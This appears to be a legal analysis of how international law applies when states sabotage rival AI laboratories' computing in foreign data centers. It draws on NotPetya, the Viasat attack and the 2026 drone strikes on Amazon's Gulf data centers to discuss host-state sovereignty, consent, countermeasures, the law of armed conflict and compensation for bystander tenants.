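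A laboratory regularly saves copies of a model during training so that it can resume after a breakdown. If the acting state deletes all of them, the laboratory may lose months of work, but the servers still work and other customers can use them. On the French view, Thailand has a claim as soon as the acting state enters the servers. On the threshold view, its claim is weak, particularly under the Czech approach, because the loss falls on a foreign company and hardly affects Thailand's economy or public services.

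If the same operation also stops a Bangkok hospital's servers for a week, Thailand's claim becomes much stronger. Harm to other tenants may therefore turn an intrusion into a breach of the host state's sovereignty, but it doesn't have the same effect for the tenants' home states. If a Kenyan ministry loses its rented server in Bangkok, it has lost data outside Kenya's territory, so Kenya would have to show that the operation interfered with its government functions or breached some other obligation.

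The threshold view also gives states a reason to choose precise methods of sabotage. Corrupting a model's files does less harm to other customers than damaging the power supply, and it exposes the acting state to fewer claims. (A missile strike on the building would breach the host state's sovereignty on any of the three views.) But a precise operation is also easier to hide, and a host state that mistakes sabotage for a software fault will not make a claim. NPR reports that in a later phase of Glowing Symphony, American operators disguised much of their interference as ordinary computer trouble.

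Some of the countries where Chinese companies rent computing power have said little about which cyber operations would breach their sovereignty. Gronke and Steinbrecher list 37 states that have published national positions on international law in cyberspace, and neither Malaysia nor Indonesia is among them. Indonesia told the July 2026 meeting that sovereignty remains "fully applicable" but did not specify what would breach it. Both governments have a practical reason to publish a position before a dispute arises, because without one an acting state can more easily claim that it did not know they would object.

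### Asking the host first

Consent would settle the question between the acting state and the host. Under Article 20 of the Articles on State Responsibility, valid consent excuses an act that stays within the limits of that consent. Someone with authority to speak for the state must give it freely, before or during the operation. A government that accepts the operation only afterwards may give up its claim, but the act was still wrongful when it happened.

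If the United States told a government that it was about to delete files there and heard nothing back, the silence would not normally count as consent. Published accounts of Glowing Symphony do not show how many of the 15 or so governments agreed. A data center operator's permission is not enough either, because a company cannot waive its government's rights. However, if the operator removes a customer's files itself, as its contract may allow, the acting state does not have to break in.

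Police forces have shown that states can cooperate in this way. In January 2021 authorities from eight countries, including Germany, the Netherlands and Ukraine, took down the criminal network Emotet, and local police handled the equipment in their own countries. Such cooperation would be much harder against a rival state's AI laboratory. Almost every government wanted the Islamic State's propaganda gone, but Thailand would gain little from helping to sabotage a paying Chinese customer, and China might retaliate.

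A host state's consent would not excuse a breach of an obligation owed to the state of another tenant. If the host state knowingly helped with that breach, it might share responsibility under Article 16. The data center's foreign owner might also bring an investment claim against the host state for allowing the damage.

### When the host fails to stop harmful use

If the host refuses, the acting state may argue that the host has broken the law by letting the rival use its territory. If so, the host would also be a responsible state, and the acting state could excuse a breach of the host's sovereignty as a countermeasure.

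The argument draws on the *Corfu Channel* case. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. It said that every state is obliged not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. Lawyers usually call this duty "due diligence".

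But the judges also held that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty. Three weeks after the explosions, the Royal Navy had swept the channel for mines without Albania's consent, partly to secure evidence. The judges accepted Albania's failure to carry out its duties only as an extenuating circumstance. Britain had not argued that the sweep was a countermeasure, so the judgment does not rule out that defence. It does show that a host's failure does not automatically entitle the injured state to enter and deal with the problem itself.

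Governments disagree about whether this duty binds states in cyberspace. Gronke and Steinbrecher report that France, Japan, Denmark, Thailand and the Czech Republic described it as an obligation, while Britain discussed it as one of the United Nations' voluntary norms. So Thailand has accepted a rule that protects its data centers and a duty that another state could accuse it of breaching.

Even where the duty applies, it covers only uses of territory that violate another state's rights. Training a powerful model does not normally violate them. When the White House accused Moonshot of using restricted chips in Thailand, its complaint was based on American export controls, which Thailand has no general duty under international law to enforce. The acting state would have a better argument if the rival were using the rented machines to run cyberattacks, or if the training broke an agreement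 that bound the rival.

The host must also know about the harmful use. A government usually cannot see what a tenant is computing, so the acting state would probably have to tell it. South Africa said at the July 2026 meeting that a state notified of harmful activity from its territory must take reasonable steps to address it. The Pentagon objected to notification mainly because word might leak. An acting state that doesn't notify the host for this reason will struggle to show that the host knowingly allowed the harmful use.

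A host state that has been warned need only make a reasonable effort to act on the warning, and Thailand and Egypt have said that this duty depends on a state's capabilities. If the host does nothing, Article 51 of the Articles on State Responsibility requires any countermeasure to be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the breach. Destroying a data center because officials were slow to respond would be hard to justify under that rule.

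## NotPetya and Viasat: two cyberattacks whose damage crossed borders

Operation Glowing Symphony did no known damage to other customers, so it gives little idea of what such damage might cost. Two attacks that Western governments blame on Russia give a better idea. In 2017, malware called NotPetya, released in Ukraine, spread through company networks and stopped factories and ports around the world. In 2022, an attack on the KA-SAT satellite network, owned by the American company Viasat, cut off Ukrainian users along with tens of thousands of other Europeans. Nobody has defended either attack as a countermeasure, but both show how harm reaches outsiders and help test how much compensation a third state could recover.

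### NotPetya: one infected office was enough

On 27 June 2017, attackers spread NotPetya through an update to M.E.Doc, accounting software that many companies in Ukraine used to file their taxes. The program scrambled a computer's disk and demanded a ransom, but paying did not bring the data back. NotPetya copied itself to other computers on the same network, using stolen passwords and a flaw in Windows. One infected machine in Ukraine exposed a multinational's offices on other continents if it had a link to headquarters.

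According to a list carried by Zinio, NotPetya cost the drugmaker Merck $870 million, FedEx $400 million through its European subsidiary TNT Express, the French construction company Saint-Gobain $384 million, and the Danish shipping company Maersk $300 million. The snack company Mondelēz lost $188 million and the manufacturer Reckitt Benckiser $129 million. The White House estimated total losses at $10 billion. These six companies account for less than $2.3 billion of that, so most of the total consists of estimated losses to other victims.

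The company figures also mix different kinds of loss. Fortune (2018) described Maersk's $300 million as the cost of replacing computers, whereas SecurityWeek reported that Maersk expected revenue lost in July to hurt its results. A tribunal would want to separate the two, because repair costs are easier to recover than lost business.

Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. Merck was still restoring its operations in late July, according to SecurityWeek, and TNT warned that it might never recover some of its data.

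Britain and then the United States publicly blamed the Russian military for NotPetya in February 2018. Russia denied it, noting that Russian computers had been infected too, but that proves little because the program copied itself across borders. The White House called the attack the "most destructive and costly cyber attack in history", the Washington Free Beacon reported, and promised international consequences. Britain said the attack showed disregard for Ukrainian sovereignty, but three months later its attorney general denied that sovereignty was a separate rule in cyberspace. Neither government identified an obligation that Russia had broken towards Denmark, France or any other country whose companies lost money.

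### Viasat: customers in one partition

The KA-SAT attack began on 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the attackers got in through a misconfigured virtual private network (VPN) appliance, which is meant to admit only authorised users. They then moved to the part of the network that operators use to manage customers' modems, and sent legitimate management commands to a large number of modems at once. The commands overwrote data that the modems needed to connect. Separately, a flood of malicious traffic from modems in Ukraine made it hard for other modems to stay online.

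Several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe lost their connections. Viasat's engineers largely stabilised the network within hours, but many customers waited much longer to get back online. A factory reset could repair the modems, but shipping new ones was often quicker. Viasat had sent out nearly 30,000 by the end of March.

The best-known victims outside Ukraine were German wind farms. CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)* records that 5,800 Enercon turbines lost remote monitoring and control for several weeks. Operators could not restart them from a distance, but the turbines could still generate electricity automatically, so the harm was much smaller than if they had stopped producing power. There seems to be no estimate of the attack's total cost comparable to the White House's figure for NotPetya.

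All the affected modems were in a single consumer partition of the network, which a subsidiary of the satellite company Eutelsat ran for Viasat. Government and mobile customers whom Viasat managed directly used the same satellite but kept their service. Partitioning therefore protected some customers, but the operator had defined this partition by line of business, so it included modems for both German wind turbines and Ukrainian offices. Cloud operators also divide their systems for commercial and technical reasons, and an attacker can't choose where those divisions fall.

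According to American and European officials cited by The Record, the Viasat attack was meant to disrupt communications within Ukraine's government and military. In May 2022 the European Union blamed Russia, calling the attack part of an illegal invasion and contrary to what all United Nations members expect of responsible states in cyberspace. The EU condemned the attack strongly but did not make a claim on behalf of any German wind farm.

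Stuxnet, malware that researchers discovered in 2010, spread widely but did little damage outside its target, Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It infected roughly 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran. Its destructive code ran only when it found industrial controllers set up like the ones that drove the plant's centrifuges, and it probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Press reports attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, but neither has admitted responsibility. The American oil company Chevron found it on its network and reported no damage, though other owners still had to pay to find and remove it. Code that checks for its target in this way would be harder to write for a cloud, where the servers a rival laboratory rents may be the same hardware as everyone else's. The code would have to recognise the laboratory by its account or its files.

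### How close must the link be?

Russia may not have breached any obligation to Germany or Denmark, because governments disagree about sovereignty. If it did, Article 31 of the Articles on State Responsibility would require it to make full reparation for the injury it caused. The International Court of Justice treated that article as customary law in its *Judgment of 9 February 2022* in the *Armed Activities* case, which set the compensation that Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo for invading it in 1998.

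The judges required "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury, so it isn't enough that the loss would not have happened without the attack. They added that this requirement may vary with the rule breached and the nature of the injury. The International Law Commission's commentary to Article 31, reproduced in the United Nations compilation, lists other tests. Some tribunals have asked whether the harm was foreseeable, others whether it was proximate. It may also matter whether the state caused the harm deliberately and whether the rule it broke was meant to prevent that kind of harm.

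Mario Oyarzábal, an Argentine member of the International Law Commission, pointed out in July 2026 that the arbitrators who settled claims from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia found these labels of limited help (Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Compensation*). They thought the choice of words often makes no difference to the result, but with malware it might. People who release a program that copies itself can hardly call its spread unforeseeable, so a foreseeability test helps NotPetya's victims. A directness test is less favorable to them, because a tribunal could find too many steps between a Ukrainian tax program and a missed delivery in New Jersey.

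Attackers usually exploit someone else's mistake. Microsoft had released a fix for the Windows flaw three months before NotPetya, and Viasat's VPN appliance was misconfigured. Neither fact would normally reduce what an attacker owed to other victims. In the *Corfu Channel* case, Albania had to pay Britain's full claim, although it had not laid the mines. A wind-farm owner could therefore claim its whole loss despite Viasat's error. Viasat itself might recover less, because Article 39 takes account of the victim's negligence. Article 39 could also reduce the claim of a company that had ignored Microsoft's fix, but only to a limited extent, since NotPetya could also use stolen passwords to enter patched computers.

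A victim must also take reasonable steps to limit the damage. It cannot recover losses that those steps would have prevented, but it can claim what it reasonably spent on them.

### "Direct" loss after the invasion of Kuwait

The largest body of practice on foreign companies' losses comes from Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait. The United Nations Security Council declared Iraq liable for "any direct loss, damage" or injury to foreign governments, nationals and corporations, and set up the UN Compensation Commission to handle the claims. The Commission received about 2.7 million claims worth $352.5 billion and awarded $52.4 billion, about 15% of the amount claimed (Iraq Business News' *UN Reparations Panel Concludes; Iraq pays $52.4bn for Kuwait Invasion*). The money came from Iraq's oil exports, and the Commission made the last payment in January 2022.

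Governments filed the claims on their companies' behalf. One of the four claims in the UN Compensation Commission's *Report and Recommendations Made by the Panel of Commissioners* (1998) concerned Gulf Cable, a Kuwaiti manufacturer whose machines Iraqi workers had carried off. The claim was for $126.6 million, including $56.1 million for lost profits, which was slightly more than the amount for machinery and other movable property.

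Another panel interpreted "direct" broadly. It dealt with 178 claims, most of them for a general decline in business and many from the tourism industry (UN Compensation Commission (1999)). It accepted that a company could recover for such a decline even if its property was undamaged and it had stayed open throughout. That is encouraging for a cloud tenant whose own equipment is untouched but whose customers cannot reach it.

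But location mattered to a panel on claims by airlines and shipping companies, which considered cancelled services country by country and looked separately at claimants with a presence in what it called the "compensable area" (UN Compensation Commission (1999)). Iraq also did not have to pay for losses caused only by the United Nations trade embargo. By analogy, a state that sabotaged a data center would owe for the outage, but probably not for sales that a company lost because its own government responded with sanctions.

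The Compensation Commission's work is good evidence of which losses count once a state is liable, but it does not help a bystander state establish liability. The Security Council had already declared Iraq liable to foreigners in general, so an Indian or Korean company did not need to show that Iraq had broken an obligation to India or Korea. Russia, like the other four permanent members, can veto any similar resolution.

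### Proof, profits and the wider economy

In *Armed Activities* the DRC also asked for about $5.7 billion for damage to its economy as a whole. The judges rejected this claim because the DRC had not shown a sufficiently direct link to Uganda's wrongful acts. *The International Court of Justice's 2022 Reparations Judgment in DRC v Uganda*, a 2025 case note, points out that they did not decide whether a state can ever recover such damage. A claim based on an estimate of how much an outage reduced national income would probably fail too, so a government would do better to collect invoices from its companies.

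The judges were more flexible about individual losses. Uganda argued that the DRC had to identify each person or property harmed, with the place and time. The judges rejected this requirement for mass injuries and said that in exceptional cases they could award a global sum within the range the evidence supported. But tribunals that accept weaker proof tend to award less. Uganda had to pay $325 million in five yearly instalments (IDSA's *International Law Matters*).

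A global sum would suit a cloud outage with 50,000 small victims. But the DRC was reconstructing events from a war some twenty years earlier, and much of the evidence had disappeared. Cloud operators keep logs of which services failed and for how long, and a tribunal could reasonably expect a government to produce those logs.

Lost profits are harder to prove than repair bills. The International Law Commission notes in its commentary to Article 36, reproduced in ILSA's *Reparation for Injury*, that tribunals dislike speculative claims and have awarded lost profits less often than losses already incurred. The Compensation Commission preferred to work from past results, and one of its panels asked for a documented history of profitable operation. The owner of the Sri Lankan shrimp farm got nothing for lost profits because the business was too new to have a record of earnings. Many AI companies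 would have the same problem. A firm that has raised $200 million but never made a profit can show what it spent on replacement servers but would struggle to prove what its delayed product would have earned.

There is little case law between states on any of this. The International Court of Justice awarded compensation only once in the twentieth century, in *Corfu Channel*. By 2024, it had dealt with compensation in three more cases (Paparinskis, *Compensation for the damage caused by internationally wrongful acts*, 2024). The International Law Commission took up the subject in 2025 and made Mārtiņš Paparinskis rapporteur for it. Chile has proposed that the project also cover compensation after a successful defence, and Oyarzábal supports this.

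### A wind farm, a shipping company and its customers

The first example is a German wind-farm operator. The attackers' commands disabled its modem, so the causal link between the attack and the harm is about as direct as it can be. The operator can claim for a replacement modem and for technicians' trips to inspect the turbines. Suppose one turbine also stopped and the operator could not restart it remotely, losing €1,500 of electricity a day. If a technician could have restarted it after three days but the operator waited thirty, it should recover €4,500 for the three days, not €45,000 for all thirty. The operator can easily prove the daily loss from its sales records.

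A Danish shipping company hit by NotPetya has a larger claim, but more of it is open to dispute. It should be able to recover the cost of rebuilding its computers, because the program damaged them directly and the attackers must have expected it to reach foreign companies with offices in Ukraine. For lost revenue, the company can claim only the profit it would have made. If it lost $200 million of bookings in July but saved $120 million in fuel and port charges, its loss is at most $80 million. The loss is smaller still if some customers shipped the same goods with the company in August.

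The shipping company's customers are one step further removed from the attack, and their claims vary widely in strength. An importer whose fruit rotted in a container because the terminal's computers were down has lost identifiable property, and the shipping records show when and where. A factory that stood idle for lack of a part has a weaker case, especially if it kept no stock or could have bought the part elsewhere. A nearby shop that sold fewer lunches because the factory was idle has almost no chance of compensation. No formula gives an exact cut-off, but I expect most tribunals would compensate the importer and refuse the shop.

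If the shipping company reimburses the importer, as Maersk did for some customers, the loss becomes part of the company's own claim, and nobody can recover it twice.

All of them still need a government that has a claim. A Danish shipping company may have customers in forty countries, and Russia may not have breached any obligation to most of those countries.

### Who paid

Companies bore the first costs of both attacks. Viasat supplied replacement modems, and NotPetya's victims rebuilt their own networks and then sought payment from their insurers.

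Governments responded with public blame, sanctions and criminal charges, none of which compensates victims. In 2020 the European Union sanctioned the Russian military intelligence unit behind NotPetya, and American prosecutors charged six of its officers. Britain and the United States did not ask Russia for money in their statements of February 2018, though a government could have done so privately. Article 31 requires reparation even without a demand, but an injured state can lose its claim under Article 45 if it acquiesces.

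In an older case, a bystander state recovered part of its costs. In 1978 a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite, Cosmos 954, crashed in Canada. Canada claimed the reasonable costs of finding and removing the radioactive debris, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half the claim, without admitting responsibility. Canada could rely on a treaty that makes states liable for damage their space objects do on the ground, even if they did nothing wrong, but no comparable treaty covers malware.

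Victims in Ukraine can file claims with a register of damage that the Council of Europe set up in 2023 (Giorgetti 2025, *International Claims Commissions as Reparations*, written as vice-chair of the register's board). The register covers only damage in Ukraine since 24 February 2022, so it excludes the German wind farms affected by the Viasat attack and all damage from NotPetya, which happened in 2017.

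Merck had property insurance against "all risks" and put its losses from NotPetya at about $1.4 billion, well above the figure on the list of victims. Several insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021, and an appeals court agreed in May 2023. The appeals judges read the exclusion as requiring some kind of military action, so it did not cover malware that reached a drug company through an accounting software update. About $700 million was still in dispute when Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, on undisclosed terms. Mondelēz had settled a similar case against its insurer, Zurich, in 2022.

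Those rulings interpreted old wording, which insurers have since changed. Since March 2023, the Lloyd's of London insurance market has required its standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function. Some of the model clauses treat attribution by the government of the country where the computers are located as the main evidence of who was responsible. A host government that names the saboteur state therefore strengthens its own claim against that state, but may also give insurers a reason not to pay its companies.

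One of the model clauses makes an exception for "bystanding cyber assets", which are computers located outside the badly affected state and used by the policyholder or its service provider. A German wind farm would probably have qualified in 2022. A Dutch firm that rents servers in Malaysia might not qualify if the sabotage was serious enough to disrupt Malaysia itself, because the clause depends on the computers' location rather than the customer's.

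## The 2026 strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers

NotPetya and the Viasat attack disabled equipment but did not damage buildings. In March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Banks and other tenants lost services, and some customers lost data permanently. The strikes were part of a war, so they fell under the law of armed conflict, which sometimes permits an attack on a data center that serves an army. In peacetime, a state that bombed a data center could not excuse the attack as a countermeasure or by pleading necessity.

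### What Amazon confirmed and what Iran claimed

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran responded by launching hundreds of drones and missiles at American bases and civilian sites in neighbouring states.

The service log of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), is the best record of the strikes on its data centers. AWS (2026) at first reported only a "localized power issue" in one of its three UAE availability zones. Several hours later it added that "objects" had struck the data center at about 4:30 p.m. local time on 1 March and started a fire. The fire department shut off the power and the backup generators while it fought the fire. About seventeen hours after the first log entry, on the morning of 2 March, AWS recorded trouble in a second UAE zone and in a zone in Bahrain, three minutes apart. It was still 1 March at Amazon's headquarters in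 Seattle, which may explain why many accounts give that date for both UAE strikes.

AWS first mentioned drones early on 3 March, Gulf time. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) quoted its statement that drones had "directly struck" two of its UAE facilities. AWS also said a drone had landed close to one of its facilities in Bahrain. It blamed the conflict in the Middle East without naming Iran.

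Iran claimed the attacks through state television, which said the Revolutionary Guards had launched them "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis from March, found no public information on whether any army was using the buildings. It also left open whether the drone in Bahrain narrowly missed Amazon's data center or was aimed at something else.

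Moffet and Travers write in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on 5 March. Later that month, drone activity disrupted AWS in Bahrain again, according to w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026), which cited Reuters. In April, AWS lost a second zone in Bahrain and, with it, the whole region.

AWS's forecasts became steadily worse:

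| Date | Condition of the two regions | When AWS expected to recover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | One UAE zone without power | Within hours |
| 2 March | Two UAE zones and one Bahrain zone without power | In a day or more |
| 30 April | UAE region unreliable, Bahrain region unavailable | In several months |
| 15 September | Data held only in one UAE zone, or only in Bahrain, beyond recovery | No date for either region |

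In mid-November, more than eight months after the first strike, AWS still listed both regions as disrupted. By comparison, AWS's October 2025 outage, which began with a software fault, lasted less than fifteen hours.

People in the UAE could not use banking and food delivery apps that ran on Amazon's cloud. The outage also affected payment firms and Careem, a Dubai ride and delivery company. Some of the harm reached customers through another tenant, the American software company Red Hat, which runs a service for other businesses on AWS's machines. On 2 March, Red Hat used its status page to advise customers in the UAE region to restore their systems from remote backups, ideally in Europe.

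### Why three zones were not enough

AWS designed S3, its main storage service, to survive the complete loss of one zone, and S3 kept working normally after the first strike. It began to fail when the second zone lost power. The third zone was still running but could not take over. Demand for its machines had risen after the first strike, and after the second strike nobody could start a new virtual machine anywhere in the region. DynamoDB, the database service behind the October 2025 outage, was also failing, and many other services could not recover until both it and S3 had recovered.

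Availability zones protect customers well against accidents. If each of three zones has a 1% chance of failing in a given month and the failures are unrelated, two or more will fail in the same month only about three times in 10,000. That calculation doesn't apply when an attacker has enough drones to hit two buildings, because the failures are then related. Christian calls the simultaneous loss unprecedented and says it defeated the standard recovery plans.

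A backup in a nearby country would not have been safe either. A Dubai company that kept its backup in Bahrain would still have had it in March but lost it in April, unless it had moved the data before then. AWS recommended using regions in Europe, the United States or Asia and the Pacific.

According to AWS, most customers in Bahrain left between the first strike and the loss of the second zone, which limited the permanent damage. The month they had to leave could matter in a claim, because a victim cannot recover losses that it could reasonably have avoided. A shop that ignored AWS's warnings for weeks would have a weak claim for the records it lost in April, while a bank legally required to keep its data in Bahrain would have a better one. Customers whose only copy of their data was in the first UAE zone had no warning.

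Tom's Hardware reported in *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* that by September the UAE was considering underground data centers. These might withstand drones but would not protect against an attack on shared control software.

### When a data center becomes a military objective

The law of armed conflict divides objects into military objectives and civilian objects, and allows armies to attack only military objectives. The standard definition of a military objective comes from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States never joined the protocol, but the definition binds them as customary law. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use effectively contributes to military action, and if destroying or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

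Whether a commercial data center is a lawful military target depends mainly on its current and planned use. Just Security stresses that a contract between Amazon and an army is not enough, because the building attacked must itself serve the army. The Pentagon buys cloud services from Amazon, but Pentagon rules generally keep its data in the United States or on the department's own premises. Armies prefer to have computing power close to the fighting, because delays matter when software helps choose targets. If any army used the Gulf data centers, it was therefore more likely to be running AI there than storing files.

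The advantage must also be current. If an army trained a model in a data center before the war and now runs it elsewhere, the earlier training does not make the building a target. A state that wanted to bomb a rival's training site after the model was finished would need the site to have some present or planned military use, such as further model training for the armed forces.

An attacker must decide whether a building is a military objective before attacking it. Under the prevailing view, an attacker that is in doubt must treat the building as civilian. Iran's stated reason therefore weakens its case, because a state may not bomb a data center to find out what the center does.

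Moffet and Travers conclude that the Iranian strikes were probably war crimes, while Just Security considers a definite judgment impossible without more information. The second position is safer because nobody outside the armed forces concerned can rule out a military customer in those buildings, and the lawfulness of an attack depends on what the attacker reasonably believed at the time. But if Iran had no better information than the public, it attacked civilian objects. Moffet and Travers had too little information to reach a similar conclusion about the strikes on Tehran's data centers, though they warn that those strikes may have been indiscriminate too.

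### Civilian servers in the same building

Suppose an army rents 40 of the 1,000 servers in a data center to analyse drone footage, and the other 960 belong to shops, clinics and a university. On the usual view, the whole building becomes a military objective, but an attack on it must also comply with two other rules to be lawful. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule on precautions requires the attacker to do what it feasibly can to avoid or reduce that harm.

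States disagree about whether the 960 civilian servers count in this assessment. The United States and Israel hold that they do not, at least where the attacker cannot hit one part of a building without damaging the rest. On this view, the attacker has to consider the technicians inside and the house next door but not the clinic's servers. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the civilian parts do count. Under that view, the attacker must weigh them against the military advantage, which may be small if the army keeps copies of its data elsewhere. The attacker must also consider a more precise method, such as a cyber operation that cuts off only the army's access.

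The ICRC's view protects cloud customers much better. The American view treats a clinic's server as a military object because of another customer in the same data center, one the clinic may not know about and could not have removed. Its supporters can reply that a missile cannot spare one rack of machines, but a commander who knows this should count the damage the missile is expected to cause.

Moffet and Travers go further, arguing that a physical attack on a mixed building may be indiscriminate even if the army really does use it, because a drone cannot single out the military servers. Taken strictly, this would let an army protect its servers by renting space beside a hospital's. To address this, they argue that the army also has a duty to keep its computing physically apart from civilian data centers, just as a state should not put a munitions factory in a residential area.

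The law already requires parties to a conflict to take feasible precautions to protect the civilians under their control from attack, which supports keeping military and civilian machines separate. Just Security gives the example of South Korea, which built a separate data center for defense. When North Korea attacked it, civilian services were not affected. Amazon also makes self-contained data centers for the Pentagon that can operate away from its commercial ones. Even if an army fails to separate its machines, the attacker still has duties towards nearby civilians.

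### Whether lost data and lost services count

Wrecking a civilian server damages a civilian object. Lawyers disagree about whether the records on it are also an "object". Tallinn Manual 2.0 says most of its experts thought data is not an object because it is intangible. The ICRC argues that replacing paper files with digital ones should not reduce their protection.

The disagreement affects what an attacker must weigh in a strike like the one in Bahrain. Suppose a drone destroys a €5,000 server that holds the only copy of a town's land register. If data is not an object, the attacker needs to weigh little more than the €5,000, unless the loss causes physical harm. If data is an object, the attacker must also weigh the loss of the register. The ICRC has the better argument, because burning a paper register would clearly damage civilian property, and the town loses the same thing when the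 register is digital. That is a reason to develop the law in this direction, but states have not yet agreed on it.

An attacker must take into account any deaths it could foresee from an outage that stops medical care, but not mere inconvenience. According to Just Security, people in Dubai losing access to their bank accounts would not count unless the outage led to physical harm, such as severe hunger. It is unsettled whether a system's loss of function can count without any physical consequence.

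Moffet and Travers worry about effects that nobody can see from outside, such as harm to a water plant or an aid agency that depends on software in the damaged building. The requirement of foresight makes such effects easy to overlook, because data centers rarely disclose what they host and an attacker can often say truthfully that it did not know about a particular user. AWS's published warnings and the outages of March 2026 make it harder for the next attacker to say that it expected no serious effects.

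These rules determine whether an attack was lawful in war, but they don't measure compensation. If the war itself was unlawful, a later claim might include a bank's lost income even if the commander did not have to count that loss when assessing the attack. Iraq had to pay for direct losses from its invasion of Kuwait without any finding that each attack had broken the law of armed conflict.

### Why the same strike would have no excuse in peacetime

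Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another. The law of armed conflict governs how states fight once a conflict exists and binds the aggressor and the victim equally, but it does not lift that ban. A strike can therefore hit a valid military objective and still be part of an illegal war.

If a state sent a drone into a data center in Malaysia in peacetime to stop a rival's training run, it could not justify the attack as a countermeasure, because countermeasures must be non-forcible. This would be true however serious the rival's earlier breach was, and even if the data center were on the rival's own territory.

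A state cannot rely on necessity either, because necessity cannot excuse aggression. Some lawyers argue that a very small use of force might not amount to aggression, so necessity could still apply, but the International Law Commission would leave such cases to the rules on the use of force. Those rules have their own exceptions, and if necessity were added to them, a state could use force whenever it feared something badly enough.

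The acting state would need Malaysia's consent, authorisation from the Security Council, or a valid claim of self-defence. Article 51 of the Charter requires an armed attack for self-defence. Many governments accept that a state may also act against an imminent attack, but training a model is not an attack, and an attack that someone might carry out with it next year is hardly imminent. The acting state would also have to justify using force in Malaysia, which had attacked nobody. Some governments, including the United States, claim a right to act where the host is "unwilling or unable" to stop an attacker there. Others reject that doctrine, and its supporters have mostly applied it to armed groups.

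The International Court of Justice examined a comparable argument in the *Oil Platforms* case, with Iran as the victim. In 1987 and 1988 the US Navy destroyed several Iranian oil platforms in the Gulf, after a missile hit an American-flagged tanker and a mine damaged an American warship. The United States said Iran was using the platforms for military purposes. In 2003 the judges held that the attacks were not lawful self-defence. They found insufficient evidence that Iran was responsible for the missile and the mine, and they noted that the United States had never complained to Iran about military activity on the platforms. Iran still received no compensation, because the Court had jurisdiction only under a commercial treaty between the two countries and found that the attacks had not interrupted any trade the treaty protected.

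A host state could likewise be right that the use of force was illegal and still find no court that can award it anything.

### The two host states

Iran's attacks on the territory of the UAE and Bahrain created an armed conflict between Iran and each of them, so they were not quite bystanders in the way the host is in the examples of sabotage in Malaysia. This does not weaken their claims, because a state attacked by another does not lose its right to reparation by becoming a party to the resulting war.

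They also have an advantage that Malaysia would lack. On 11 March 2026 the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 2817* on Iran's attacks against the six states of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) and Jordan, with thirteen votes in favor and two abstentions. The Security Council determined that the attacks breached international law and deplored the targeting of civilian objects, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2817* (2026). The UAE therefore has authoritative support for the first step of its claim and would not need to prove who sent the drones, which is usually the hardest part after a cyberattack.

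The New Arab's *UN Security Council demands Iran halt attacks on Gulf states* reports that the resolution did not mention the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, and that Iran's ambassador called the resolution a "blatant misuse" of the Council. Iran's main argument against the Gulf states is that some of them helped those strikes. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes letting another state use one's territory to commit aggression. Iran would have to prove both that the American campaign was aggression and that the particular Gulf state had allowed its territory to be used for it. Even then, the argument could not justify an attack on a data center that did no military work.

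### Amazon and the United States

The United States is in the weakest position of the governments involved, even though an American company owned the cloud business that Iran hit. It could in principle take up Amazon's claim, but it had attacked Iran first, and Iran would answer any claim for a few buildings with a far larger one for the damage in Iran. The United States also cannot use the commercial treaty that gave the International Court of Justice jurisdiction in *Oil Platforms*, because it ended that treaty in 2019.

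Amazon may have a better chance of compensation through the host states. If local subsidiaries own the damaged buildings, the UAE and Bahrain can include those losses in their own claims. Bahrain also has an investment treaty with the United States, so Amazon might consider a claim against Bahrain for failing to protect the site. Amazon would have to show that Bahrain neglected some reasonable precaution, which may be hard because few governments could guarantee stopping every drone in a barrage of hundreds.

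AWS customers are unlikely to recover much from Amazon, because its standard agreement excuses failures caused by war, though AWS did suspend billing in the two regions. They are also less likely than Merck was to recover their losses from insurers, because a drone strike during a war is the typical case for a war exclusion. A company would probably need separate war cover.

### A tenant from a country outside the war

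An Indian software firm that rented servers in Dubai and lost its customers' records would get little help from the law of neutrality, even though India was not a party to the conflict. Property that a neutral's nationals keep in a country at war generally has no more protection than local property. The *Cysne* arbitrators had the same situation in mind when they mentioned neutral residents who suffer from a reprisal.

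India still has a better argument after a drone strike than after most cyber operations. The ban on aggression is an obligation to the international community as a whole, and the same is probably true of the basic rules that protect civilians in war. Under Article 42 of the Articles on State Responsibility, India could claim as an injured state if a breach of such an obligation specially affected it. The loss of one firm's records would hardly meet that test, but the destruction of an Indian government database might.

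Article 48 also allows any state to invoke responsibility for the breach of such an obligation, even if it is not injured itself. It may demand that the wrongdoer stop, and may claim reparation on behalf of the injured state or the obligation's intended beneficiaries. India could argue that these beneficiaries include civilian owners of servers. The Commission admitted that this part of Article 48 went somewhat beyond existing law, so India would be relying on a rule that courts have barely tested.

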